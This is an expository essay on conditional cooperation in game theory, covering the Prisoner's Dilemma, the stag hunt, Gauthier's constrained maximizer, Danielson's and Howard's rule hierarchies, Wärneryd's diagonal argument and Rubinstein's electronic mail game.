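# Conditional cooperation and the circularity of verified trust

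## Why an agent cooperates only if it expects others to

In conditional cooperation, an agent cooperates if the other agents meet some condition, usually that they will cooperate too, and otherwise defects, which means that it withholds its cooperation. Such an agent is called a *conditional cooperator* and may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. For example, a farmer helps with a neighbour's harvest if she expects help with her own, and a government disarms if it believes that its rival is disarming.

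Cooperating only if it expects others to is an agent's natural response to the risk of cooperating alone. This rule becomes hard to apply when everyone follows it, because each agent waits for assurance that the others will cooperate, and whether they will depends on what assurance they have about it. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume described forms of this problem in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has since made it more precise, mostly through two simple games. The games differ in what an agent would have to know about its partner to have a reason to cooperate.

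### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can get only token sentences on firearms charges. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the idea to psychologists.

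Staying silent counts as cooperating here, since the partner is the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting. Numbers can stand for how good each outcome is for a player:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Player defects | 3 | 1 |

Both players face the same table. A player who defects gets 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Defection therefore *dominates* cooperation, meaning that it is better whatever the partner does. Yet if both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

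Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a choice for each player such that none gains by changing its own choice alone. A player who switches from mutual defection to cooperation alone drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player can move from 2 to 3 by defecting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, each player only has to know its own payoffs to reason that it should defect, even if it knows nothing about its partner's character, reasoning or wishes.

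### The stag hunt

The stag hunt comes from a passage in Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together. Either can instead leave his post and catch a hare alone, which is a smaller prize but a safe one. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gave the game these payoffs:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
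| Player hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

Hunting stag, the cooperative choice, yields 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 if the partner hunts hare. Hunting hare yields 3 either way. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both hunt stag and one in which both hunt hare. Both hunters prefer the first, so only doubt about each other can keep them from it.

Small changes in a situation can turn one game into another. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2009) describes two men in a rowboat with a hot dinner waiting across the lake. If they sit one behind the other and each has a pair of oars, each will row regardless of what the other does, because he wants his dinner. If they sit side by side with one oar each, a man who rows alone turns the boat in circles, so they are in a stag hunt.

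Let *p* be the probability a hunter assigns to his partner hunting stag. Hunting stag brings him 4 with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4*p* on average. Hunting hare is worth 3 whatever his partner does. Stag is therefore at least as good when 4*p* ≥ 3, that is, when *p* is at least 3/4. A hunter who puts the chance at 80 per cent should hunt stag and one who puts it at 70 per cent should hunt hare, even if both want exactly the same things.

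A hunter with no idea what his partner will do might treat the two choices as equally likely. Hunting stag then has an expected payoff of 2 and hunting hare 3, so he hunts hare. Game theorists call hare hunting the *risk-dominant* equilibrium because hunting hare does better against a partner who is equally likely to hunt either animal. Risk dominance depends on the payoffs. If a hare were worth only 1, the threshold would fall to 1/4 and stag hunting would be risk-dominant.

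The threshold is also harder to meet as the party grows. Suppose that ten hunters must all stay at their posts, and that each treats the others' choices as independent. Each of the other nine must then be about 97 per cent likely to stay for the chance that they all stay to reach 3/4. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow, but a thousand could not.

### Why belief is not enough in the Prisoner's Dilemma

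The same calculation gives a different result in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the partner cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Defecting is worth 1 more whatever the value of *p*, so a player who is certain that the partner will cooperate has as much reason to defect as one who is certain that it will not.

In 1967, the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two kinds of many-player game. As Hammond (2008) describes it in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, Sen's "assurance problem" is a game in which cooperating is best only if everyone else cooperates. Its players would do well if something made them confident enough that the others would cooperate. In the "isolation paradox", the many-player form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, that confidence would not give players a reason to cooperate.

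In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, it can matter whether the partner's act depends on the player's *disposition*, which is the player's settled rule for how to act, as distinct from the single act it performs. Suppose the partner cooperates with probability *q* if the player is disposed to cooperate with it, and with probability *r* if the player is disposed to defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*q* and defecting 1 + 2*r*, so the cooperative disposition does better when *q* exceeds *r* by more than 1/2. A partner who cooperates only with cooperators therefore gives the player a reason to cooperate, while a partner who cooperates with everybody does not, because *q* and *r* both equal 1.

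Such a dependence might come from similarity between the players. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces this argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. The argument is that two rational players in the same position will make the same choice, so they are really choosing between 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect. The standard reply is that a player's choice does not cause the partner's, so defecting still adds 1 whatever the partner does. Philosophers remain divided over this. Hammond takes a position somewhere between the two sides, arguing that people can sustain cooperation if they act as if their own choice influenced the others, even without believing that it does. Hammond calls this "rational folly".

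The dependence is less controversial if the partner can see the agent's disposition and respond to it, since the disposition then has an ordinary effect on what the partner does. But once the partner has decided to cooperate, the agent would still gain by defecting, and the partner can work this out. A passing intention to cooperate is therefore of little use. The agent needs a rule that it will actually follow when it has to act, which is easier to imagine of a computer program than of a person.

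### What the condition is for, and what it is about

One purpose of making cooperation conditional can be protection. In *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes holds that a man should be willing to give up his right to all things "when others are so too". If he gave up his right while others kept theirs, he would only "expose himself to prey". Barasz and colleagues formalize this idea by calling an agent *unexploitable* if it never cooperates with another agent that defects on it. An agent that always defects meets this definition, so protection alone is no reason to cooperate.

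The other purpose of the condition is to give the partner a reason to cooperate. Against an agent that cooperates unconditionally, a partner gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a conditional cooperator that judges its partners correctly, the partner gets only 1 by defecting and still gets 2 by cooperating. This reverses the partner's incentive, provided that the partner knows about the condition. If the condition is secret, it still protects the agent but doesn't motivate the partner. An agent that falsely claims it can detect defectors may motivate a partner who believes the claim, but has no protection from a partner who doesn't believe it.

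In the stag hunt, the partner already prefers to cooperate with a cooperator, so an agent that cooperates conditionally needs the condition only to protect itself from cooperating alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the partner would gain by defecting against a cooperator, so the condition must also give the partner a reason to cooperate.

An agent can make its cooperation conditional on its partner's act or on its partner's belief. If the condition is that the partner cooperates, and the two move at the same time, the agent has to predict the act because it cannot observe it yet. The condition may instead be that the partner expects the agent to cooperate. In the stag hunt, knowing this is nearly as good as knowing the act, because a rational hunter who thinks the other is at least 3/4 likely to hunt stag has reason to hunt stag too. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is no safeguard, because a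 partner who is sure the agent will cooperate can still defect and take the payoff of 3.

Finally, the condition may refer to the partner's *disposition*, which covers what the partner would do in cases that never arise. A partner that cooperates with everyone meets a condition about acts. The philosopher Peter Danielson favours a stricter rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls reciprocal cooperation. An agent with this rule cooperates if the partner would cooperate in return *and* would defect if the agent defected. It therefore defects against an unconditional cooperator and receives 3. David Gauthier's "constrained maximizer" cooperates with the same partner and receives 2, because it requires only that its cooperation would be met with cooperation.

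### Hume's two farmers

Letting one party go first may not solve the problem that neither can see what the other will do. Hume gives an example in *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). One farmer's corn is ripe today and his neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow. Both would profit from working together on both days, but they feel no kindness for each other, and each knows it. The neighbour expects no gratitude, so he does not help today. He then gets no help tomorrow, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

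With the payoffs above, we can reason backwards from the second day. If the farmer who moves second has been helped, he gets 3 by staying at home and 2 by returning the help. If he has not been helped, he gets 1 by staying at home and 0 by helping. He stays at home either way. The farmer who moves first can foresee this, so he expects 0 from helping and 1 from not helping, and does not help. The second mover knows what his partner did, but this gives him no reason to cooperate.

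If the second farmer instead adopted a rule of copying whatever the first one does, and the first knew that the rule was firm, the first would help and both would end up with 2. But this pair of choices is not a Nash equilibrium, because the second farmer could switch to never helping and get 3. He would benefit from binding himself to the rule, but if he can't, he gains by dropping it once the first farmer has helped. Hobbes makes the same complaint about agreements that no power enforces, where whoever performs first "has no assurance the other will perform after".

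In the stag hunt, the problem is solved completely if the hunters act one after the other. If the first hunter has done his part for the stag, the second gets 4 by doing hers and 3 by going after a hare, so she does her part. The first hunter foresees this and starts with the stag. She already prefers to cooperate if he does, so seeing him do his part is all the assurance she needs. He needs to know only her payoffs and that she will act sensibly on them.

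### Where assurance might come from

Hume's own remedy was the promise, which puts a person under "the penalty of never being trusted again" if he breaks it. That penalty matters only if there will be further dealings, so the game is now a repeated one. Skyrms works out the effect of repetition. Suppose that each round has a 0.6 chance of being followed by another, and that each player is either a defector, who always defects, or a retaliator, who cooperates until the partner defects and then never cooperates again. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs above, two retaliators expect a total of 5 each and two defectors expect 2.5 each. When a defector meets a retaliator, the defector expects 4.5 and the retaliator 1.5. These payoffs make the choice between the two strategies a stag hunt, in which retaliation is worth choosing only if the partner is a retaliator with probability of at least 2/3.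 Repetition makes cooperation possible, but each player still needs some reason to expect the other to cooperate.

Hobbes preferred a sovereign who punishes those who break their word. This too works by changing the payoffs, and it doesn't help parties who have no such authority above them.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that in many stag hunts it is useless for the players to tell each other what they intend to do. In his example, a hare hunter does better if the partner goes after the stag, perhaps because that leaves more hares. Each player therefore wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he plans to do himself. He will announce "stag" either way, so the announcement carries no information. John Harsanyi had earlier given weight to both risk dominance and the players' shared preference for the better equilibrium, but Aumann's argument persuaded him to rely on risk dominance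 alone.

Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested the claim on 252 people in Barcelona. In each pair, one player could send a written, non-binding statement of intent. Both players cooperated in 86 per cent of pairs with messages, compared with 13 to 21 per cent without them, depending on the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same kind of message, 79 per cent of senders said they would cooperate, but only 10 per cent of all choices were cooperative.

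The stag hunt result is less secure than it looks. When senders had to choose their action before writing the message, behaviour moved back towards what Aumann predicted. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, let both players send messages and found agreements fragile in games of Aumann's type. By Charness's account of their figures, players announced cooperation 81 per cent of the time and cooperated 42 per cent of the time. In a game where the safe payoff did not depend on the partner, as in the stag hunt with payoffs 4, 3 and 0, they cooperated 77 per cent of the time. Messages can therefore persuade people to cooperate if they would gladly do so once sure of each other, but have almost no effect where the listener knows that the speaker would profit from breaking the agreement.

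That leaves a single encounter with no enforcement, in which neither party moves first and neither can rely on what the other says. Each might still be able to examine the other's disposition. Suppose both are conditional cooperators, and A finds that B will cooperate if assured that A will. Whether B has that assurance depends on what A will do, but A hasn't decided because it is waiting to find out about B. Neither intends to exploit the other, and each would cooperate if it were certain that the other would. If both wait for assurance, it is unclear what that assurance could be based on.

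## How the condition comes to refer to itself

When two conditional cooperators, A and B, each wait for assurance about the other, A's behaviour depends on B's and B's depends on A's. Some pairs of conditional rules still determine what both agents do. Others allow more than one outcome, and with some pairs the agents cannot both follow their rules.

### Rules that copy each other

The simplest conditional rule is to do whatever the partner does. Suppose A and B both adopt it in a Prisoner's Dilemma and move at the same time. We can check, for each of the four possible outcomes, whether each agent has kept its rule.

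| Outcome | A does the same as B | B does the same as A |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Yes | Yes |
| Only A cooperates | No | No |
| Only B cooperates | No | No |
| Both defect | Yes | Yes |

Both agents follow their rules whether they both cooperate or both defect. They would prefer mutual cooperation, but the rule has no clause about payoffs, so it doesn't favour either outcome.

Now suppose that B switches to doing the opposite of whatever A does.

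| Outcome | A does the same as B | B does the opposite of A |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Yes | No |
| Only A cooperates | No | Yes |
| Only B cooperates | No | Yes |
| Both defect | Yes | No |

Every outcome now breaks one of the rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these two pairs to show how hard it is to decide which strategies are possible for players who can see each other's intentions. The pairs resemble the sentences "This sentence is true," which can be true or false without contradiction, and "This sentence is false," which leads to a contradiction either way.

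The problem arises only because each agent's choice depends on the other's. If A always cooperates, B will cooperate if it copies A and defect if it does the opposite. Hume's second farmer could have copied the first without difficulty, because the first would already have acted.

Computer programs with such rules may never make a move. Suppose program A runs B's code to find out what B does, and B runs A's code for the same reason. A's simulation of B then contains a simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on. A programmer can stop this by making the programs cooperate by default once the simulations reach a certain depth. Two programs that copy each other will then cooperate, but they would both defect if the programmer had chosen defection as the default. No default can help when one program copies the other and the other does the opposite, because any pair of moves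 breaks one program's rule.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizer

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that self-interest alone can give people a reason to act morally. He compared two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* always does what it expects to be best for itself, so it defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with partners who are similarly disposed, provided that it expects to benefit, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer. If everyone can see everyone else's disposition, a player's payoffs are supposed to be these:

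| | Partner is constrained | Partner is straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Player is constrained | 2 | 1 |
| Player is straightforward | 1 | 1 |

According to this table, being a constrained maximizer is never worse and sometimes better. An agent could adopt this disposition without knowing anything about its partner, whereas an agent that cooperated unconditionally would risk a payoff of 0.

Gauthier denied that the argument was circular. The agent compares the two dispositions while treating everyone else's disposition as fixed, so it can choose without waiting for anyone else to choose. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, asks what follows if other people's dispositions depend on the agent's own. If people form their dispositions by looking at one another, the mutual dependence returns at an earlier stage, when they choose their dispositions.

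The constrained maximizer's rule contains a second circle. When two constrained maximizers meet, each cooperates if it expects to benefit, and it benefits only if the other cooperates. The philosopher Richmond Campbell called this "the circularity problem". As MacIntosh (1991) describes it in *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, if each agent is disposed to cooperate just if the other is, then neither is yet disposed to cooperate, and nothing will ever trigger cooperation. The two agents are in the same position as the two copiers. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit their dispositions, and the 2 in the table is based on the assumption that they will cooperate.

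Making the condition refer to the partner's disposition instead of the partner's action doesn't obviously help. A constrained maximizer is then an agent that cooperates with constrained maximizers, which defines the term by using it. Substituting the definition for the term gives "an agent that cooperates with agents that cooperate with constrained maximizers", which still contains the term and so needs the same substitution again.

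*No Place to Hide* discusses solutions by Campbell and Danielson to what it calls "Gauthier's coherence problem". *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) cites Holly Smith, Danielson and Ken Binmore among Gauthier's critics. Each player must be able to detect the other's disposition, and the paper adds that how well each can do so must also be common knowledge. This means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

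In *Observable Strategies* (2009), the economist Karl Wärneryd objects that Gauthier's table omits other possible dispositions, a problem that Binmore and Ariel Rubinstein had noted in some form before. An agent could cooperate with constrained and straightforward maximizers alike. It could also do the reverse of what a constrained maximizer does, defecting against constrained maximizers and cooperating with straightforward ones. Once these two dispositions are included, we need to know how a constrained maximizer treats agents who have them, and the original description doesn't settle that.

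The missing dispositions also affect Gauthier's argument. If a constrained maximizer defects against both newcomers, it gets 1 against the agent that rewards straightforward maximizers, while a straightforward maximizer gets 3. Constrained maximizers therefore no longer do at least as well as straightforward maximizers against every partner, and an agent would need some idea of whom it is likely to meet before choosing to be one.

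### Danielson's programs

In *Artificial Morality* (1992), Danielson approached the problem by writing programs that could examine one another's strategies and entering them in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. A disposition in this setting is a fixed procedure, and running it shows whether it produces a move against a given partner.

It is unclear what a program that followed Gauthier's rule literally would do against a copy of itself, or whether it would move at all. Danielson managed to write an approximation that does move and that cooperates with its copy. He did the same for his own stricter rule, reciprocal cooperation, which also requires that the partner would answer defection with defection. From the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two programs score as follows with the payoffs used here:

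| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against an unconditional defector | Against the constrained maximizer | Against the reciprocal cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained maximizer | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The approximate constrained maximizer cannot reach a move against some opponents, so Danielson's method avoids the circle in many pairings but not all.

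In *Artificial Morality and Artificial Law*, Philipps (1994) sorts rules into levels to show where the remaining difficulty comes from. At level zero, an agent cooperates or defects. A level-one rule gives a response to each of those two acts, so there are four level-one rules: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner, and do the opposite of the partner. Philipps treats Gauthier's rule as the copying rule. A level-two rule gives a response to each of the four level-one rules, so there are 16 level-two rules. Reciprocal cooperation is the level-two rule of cooperating with copiers and defecting against everyone else.

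When a reciprocal cooperator meets a copier, their rules determine both moves. The reciprocal cooperator cooperates because its partner is a copier, and the copier cooperates too. But when two reciprocal cooperators meet, neither has an instruction for a partner of that kind. A level-three rule would supply one, but there are 65,536 such rules, and two agents that both used level-three rules would have the same gap. Neither reciprocal cooperator can safely commit to cooperating first, because the other would exploit it.

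Philipps suggests that two agents with the same rule cooperate by default when the rule does not settle what they should do. Danielson had earlier proposed a narrower version. Philipps's default ends the deadlock, but it is an extra instruction that does not follow from the original condition, and the agents can apply it only if they can tell that their rules are the same.

Gauthier objected to Danielson's agent on moral grounds, calling it a "moral monster" because it preys on the innocent. Danielson replied that unconditional cooperators sustain defectors, so agents that cooperate with unconditional cooperators indirectly support defectors. By this reasoning, a farmer should kill the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. Philipps thinks that no lawmaker could accept such a principle, and doubts that exploitation is always the more rational policy. A merchant who offers a fair price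 only to customers who bargain for it gains from the careless ones but spends time haggling with the others. Philipps points to Max Weber's account of American department stores, which did well partly because customers could rely on the marked price. That advantage depends on costs and reputations that the payoffs of a single Prisoner's Dilemma do not include.

### Howard's metagames

Nigel Howard had already used levels to avoid the circle. In his hierarchy of *metagames*, the players take turns gaining the ability to respond to each other's strategies. The bottom level is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, in which A and B each cooperate or defect. One level up, B may choose any of the four rules for responding to A's act. At the next level, A may choose any of the 16 rules for responding to B's rule. A's rule refers to B's rule, which refers only to A's act, so the chain of references ends.

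If only B has conditional rules, the one equilibrium is mutual defection, as with Hume's two farmers. The extra level changes this, because A can now respond to B's choice of rule. Suppose that A cooperates if B copies and defects if B has any other rule. B's options are then these:

| B's rule | A's act | B's act | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Cooperate | Cooperate | 2 |
| Always cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |
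| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |
| Do the opposite of A | Defect | Cooperate | 0 |

B does best by copying. A cannot improve on its own rule either, because if it defected against a copier, both would defect and A would get 1 instead of 2. The two rules therefore form a Nash equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Howard found an equilibrium with these payoffs at this level and at every higher one, whichever player moves up first.

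The hierarchy does not determine which agent plays at which level. In the example, A's rule is the same as Danielson's reciprocal cooperation, and B's is plain copying. If both agents use B's rule, there are two consistent outcomes. If both use A's rule, each can deal with the four simple rules but has no rule for a partner like itself. The agents have no conflict of interest over the roles, since each gets 2 in either one, but they still need a way to assign them. If one party has to make its rule public before the other, as a government might by passing a law, the order can settle the levels, but two agents that meet as equals have no such order.

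### Why players cannot see each other's complete strategies

Each longer list of rules makes possible an even longer list of ways to respond to it, as the sequence 2, 4, 16, 65,536 suggests. Wärneryd proves that no list can be complete, even an infinite one.

Let *A* now stand for the set of acts, here cooperating and defecting, and let *S* be the set of all strategies that a player could have. A strategy assigns an act to everything that the player might observe before acting. If what the player observes is the partner's strategy, then each strategy must assign an act to every member of *S*. A complete set of strategies would therefore have to satisfy

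*S* = {*s* : *S* → *A*},

which means that *S* is the set of all functions from *S* to *A*.

Suppose there is such a set, *S*. Every strategy *s* in it has a response to every strategy in the set, including itself. Let *s*(*s*) be what *s* does against a copy of itself. Define a strategy *s*′ that defects against every *s* that cooperates with its copy and cooperates with every *s* that defects against its copy. Since *s*′ assigns an act to every member of *S*, it should be in *S* too.

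But *s*′ cannot be in *S*, because it responds to each strategy in *S* differently from how that strategy responds to its own copy. If *s*′ were in *S*, it would have to respond to its own copy differently from how it responds to its own copy. Assuming that *S* exists therefore leads to a contradiction. This is a *diagonal argument*, like the one Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It works whenever there are at least two acts. With only one act, a set containing a single strategy would satisfy the equation, but nobody would have a choice to make.

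The proof rules out a game in which players may use any rule they like and can also see each other's rules in full. It does not show that two particular agents cannot recognise each other and cooperate. Wärneryd argues that the other rules matter even to a conditional cooperator that defects against everything except its own kind, because an equilibrium is a claim that neither player has a better strategy available, and this claim has no definite meaning until someone specifies which strategies are available.

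A model must therefore restrict either the strategies or what the players can observe. Game theorists who have players submit computer programs restrict the strategies, because programs cannot express every possible function. Wärneryd instead restricts what the players observe.

### Seeing only a class of strategies

In Wärneryd's alternative, strategies fall into a small number of classes, and a player sees only the class of its partner's strategy. With two classes and two acts, a strategy needs just two instructions, so there are four strategies. CD, for example, means "cooperate with a partner in class 1 and defect against a partner in class 2".

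Suppose that CD is the only member of class 1, while CC, DC and DD make up class 2. If two players both have CD, each sees that the other is in class 1, and both cooperate. If one has CD and the other has CC, the first sees class 2 and defects, while the second cooperates. Working through the other pairs in the same way gives the player's payoffs:

| Player's strategy | Partner has CD | Partner has CC | Partner has DC | Partner has DD |
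|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| CC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DC | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| DD | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

CD is the best reply to a partner with CD, since it yields 2 and the alternatives yield 1 or 0. Two players with CD are therefore in equilibrium, and they cooperate. This time the definition is not circular, because CD refers to class labels and each label has a fixed list of members. A player can therefore apply the rule without first working out what its partner will do.

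The conditional cooperator can share a class with the unconditional cooperator. Suppose CC and CD form class 1, and DC and DD form class 2. A player facing CD now gets 2 by playing CD or CC and 1 by playing DC or DD, so CD against CD is again an equilibrium. The players cannot tell a conditional cooperator from an unconditional one, but they learn what the partner plans to do with members of class 1, which is all they need to know. CD gets 3 from an unconditional cooperator in the first arrangement, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator would, and 2 in the second, as Gauthier's constrained maximizer would.

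Being able to see classes makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure it. In the table above, DD against DD is also an equilibrium, since a player facing DD can get no more than 1. Wärneryd also proves a general result for two-player games with finitely many acts. If an average of the game's outcomes gives each player more than it could secure against a partner trying to keep its payoff low, then for a suitable choice of classes, some equilibrium comes as close to that average as one likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma this includes averages that favour one side, such as 2.4 for one player and 1.2 for the other.

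The construction also depends on reliable labels. If players reported their own classes, a defector would claim to belong to class 1. Wärneryd doubts that evolution would give people dependable outward signs of their dispositions, although the economist Robert Frank has argued that it did. If every conditional cooperator had a green beard, a defector with a green beard would profit from their trust. The construction suits contracts and other public commitments better, because an outsider can check which class a strategy of that kind belongs to.

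### Why keep to the disposition?

Suppose both agents are constrained maximizers, both know it, and each is confident that the other will cooperate. Each would still gain by defecting. Philosophers call this the *compliance problem*, and it would remain even if the condition were not circular. MacIntosh separates it from the question of whether to acquire the disposition. An agent may have good reason to show its partner that it is a conditional cooperator, but then have no good reason to act like one.

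Gauthier replies that an act is rational if it comes from a rational disposition, and that a disposition is rational if the agent can expect having it to be best for itself. On the usual view, as Parfit (2001) explains, this test applies directly to acts. Gauthier concedes that the constrained maximizer knowingly passes up the better payoff, but he holds that it still acts rationally because agents with its disposition get 2, while straightforward maximizers get 1.

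MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that the best disposition under this test changes over time. Before the partner has chosen, an agent does best as a constrained maximizer, because that disposition persuades the partner to cooperate. Once the partner has cooperated, the agent does best as a straightforward maximizer, so by Gauthier's own standard it should change its disposition if it can, and then defect. A partner who foresees this will not cooperate.

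The agent could prevent this by making its disposition permanent. The partner could then rely on it, and acquiring it would be sensible. But MacIntosh argues that such an agent is not acting for a reason when it cooperates. It has installed a mechanism that makes it cooperate when it would prefer to defect, much as a person might arrange to be hypnotized. Its cooperation would be neither voluntary nor rational, so it would not help Gauthier show that cooperation can be both.

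Sobel rejects the test itself, arguing that the benefits of having an attitude do not decide whether it is rational. For example, someone might be sure that only people who do not want wealth ever become wealthy. This person would benefit from losing the desire for wealth, but in Sobel's view the desire can still be rational if it would survive full reflection on wealth itself.

These objections damage Gauthier's reply more for some agents than for others. If a designer fixes an agent's behaviour in advance, the partner only needs to know that the agent will cooperate, and it makes no practical difference whether cooperating counts as rational. Gauthier's reply is therefore a good account of what kind of agent to build. It is much weaker as advice to an agent that can reconsider just before it acts, which is the case that matters for most agreements between people.

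MacIntosh's solution is for the agent to change what it wants. If it comes to prefer cooperating with agents that share this preference, it will have no reason to defect later and will not be acting under any constraint. But not every change of preference works. Suppose both agents adopt the preferences of Sen's assurance problem, which turns their Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt. If they act in secret, neither has a reason to cooperate, even when they know each other's new preferences.

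MacIntosh therefore proposes a more elaborate ranking. The agent's strongest preference is to defect against anyone who is likely to defect, and against anyone who cooperates or defects unconditionally. Its second is for mutual cooperation. Its third is to cooperate with agents that share the first two preferences and are not likely to defect. This definition is not circular, because the first two preferences do not mention the kind of agent they help to define.

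The condition is still circular because of the word "likely". Whether the partner is likely to defect depends on what it expects the agent to do, and that expectation depends in turn on what it thinks the agent expects of it. If each thinks the other is likely to defect, both will defect, and both beliefs will turn out to be correct. If neither thinks so, both will cooperate. Their preferences are the same in both cases, and only their beliefs about each other differ.

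## Beliefs about each other's beliefs

In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter needs to be at least 3/4 sure that his partner will hunt stag too. She is in the same position, so to predict her choice he has to consider how sure she is of him. Her confidence depends on how sure she thinks he is of her, and so on without end.

A doubt at any point in this series of beliefs can keep the two from hunting stag. Suppose he would like to hunt stag but thinks she expects him to hunt hare. He then expects her to hunt hare, so he hunts hare too. If he thinks instead that she thinks he expects her to hunt hare, he needs one more step of reasoning but still hunts hare.

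### Common knowledge

In *Convention* (1969), a book about how people coordinate without an explicit agreement, the philosopher David Lewis described common knowledge, which leaves no room for such doubts. People have common knowledge of a fact when they all know it, all know that they all know it, and so on without end. Nobody can think through infinitely many levels, but Lewis showed that a single event can support them all. Suppose a stag walks between two hunters who are facing each other. Each has reason to believe that this has happened, and the event gives each reason to believe that the other has noticed it too. It also shows them that there is a stag. If each credits the other with ordinary powers of reasoning, every further level follows from these three conditions.

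Aumann formalized common knowledge in 1976. In his model, each person has limited information and cannot tell some possible situations apart. One hunter may be unable to tell situation 1 from situation 2, and the other unable to tell 2 from 3, so a chain of confusions links 1 to 3. A fact is common knowledge if no such chain leads from the actual situation to one where the fact is false.

Lismont and Mongin (2018) observe that most definitions of common knowledge either list the levels one by one or are circular. In a circular definition, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge. This circularity is harmless because Aumann's test determines which facts are common knowledge without using the term.

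The hunters can have common knowledge of the payoffs, including that both would prefer to share a stag, and still each expect the other to hunt hare. Common knowledge that both will hunt stag would be enough, but that is what they are trying to establish. If they already have some reason to expect stag hunting, such as a custom, common knowledge of the situation keeps doubts about what the other knows from undermining that expectation.

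### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein showed in 1989 that a long series of confirmed messages can be a poor substitute for common knowledge. The argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* also works with the payoffs of the stag hunt. In this version, there is no stag in the forest with probability 0.51, and anyone who hunts one gets 0. With probability 0.49 there is a stag, and the payoffs are the usual 4, 3 and 0.

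Only Lizzi can see whether there is a stag. If there is, her computer automatically sends a message to Joanna's. Joanna's computer confirms it, Lizzi's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost. At the end, each player sees only how many messages her own computer has sent.

| What happened | Lizzi's count | Joanna's count | Probability |
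|---|---|---|---|
| There is no stag | 0 | 0 | 51% |
| Lizzi's first message got lost | 1 | 0 | 0.490% |
| Joanna's first reply got lost | 1 | 1 | 0.485% |
| Lizzi's second message got lost | 2 | 1 | 0.480% |
| Joanna's second reply got lost | 2 | 2 | 0.475% |

The table continues in the same way for ever. We can now work out what each player should do, starting with the lowest counts.

If Lizzi's count is 0, she knows there is no stag, so she hunts hare. If Joanna's count is 0, either there is no stag or the first message got lost. The chance that there is a stag is 0.49 divided by 51.49, or about 1 per cent, so Joanna hunts hare too.

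If Lizzi's count is 1, she knows that there is a stag but has received no reply. Either her message got lost or Joanna's reply did. The first is slightly more likely, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, Joanna's count is 0 and she hunts hare. Joanna is therefore less than 50 per cent likely to hunt stag. Lizzi would hunt stag only if that chance were at least 75 per cent, so she hunts hare.

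If Joanna's count is 1, she knows there is a stag and that Lizzi knows it. But her reply is slightly more likely to have got lost than Lizzi's next message, and if her reply got lost, Lizzi's count is 1 and Lizzi hunts hare. Joanna therefore hunts hare too. The same reasoning applies to every higher count, so they never hunt the stag.

When there is a stag, at least ten messages arrive about 90 per cent of the time. Both players then know there is a stag, know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels, yet they do no better than if they had exchanged no messages. In Aumann's terms, a chain of confusions leads from every row of the table back to the top row, where there is no stag.

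The result depends on how much a hare is worth. If it were worth only 1, Lizzi would need to be only 25 per cent sure that Joanna would hunt stag. Lizzi could then hunt stag with a count of 1, provided that Joanna hunts stag whenever she has received a message. The argument also requires each player to be certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. If Lizzi thought that Joanna would probably just hunt stag after five confirmations, she would have good reason to do the same.

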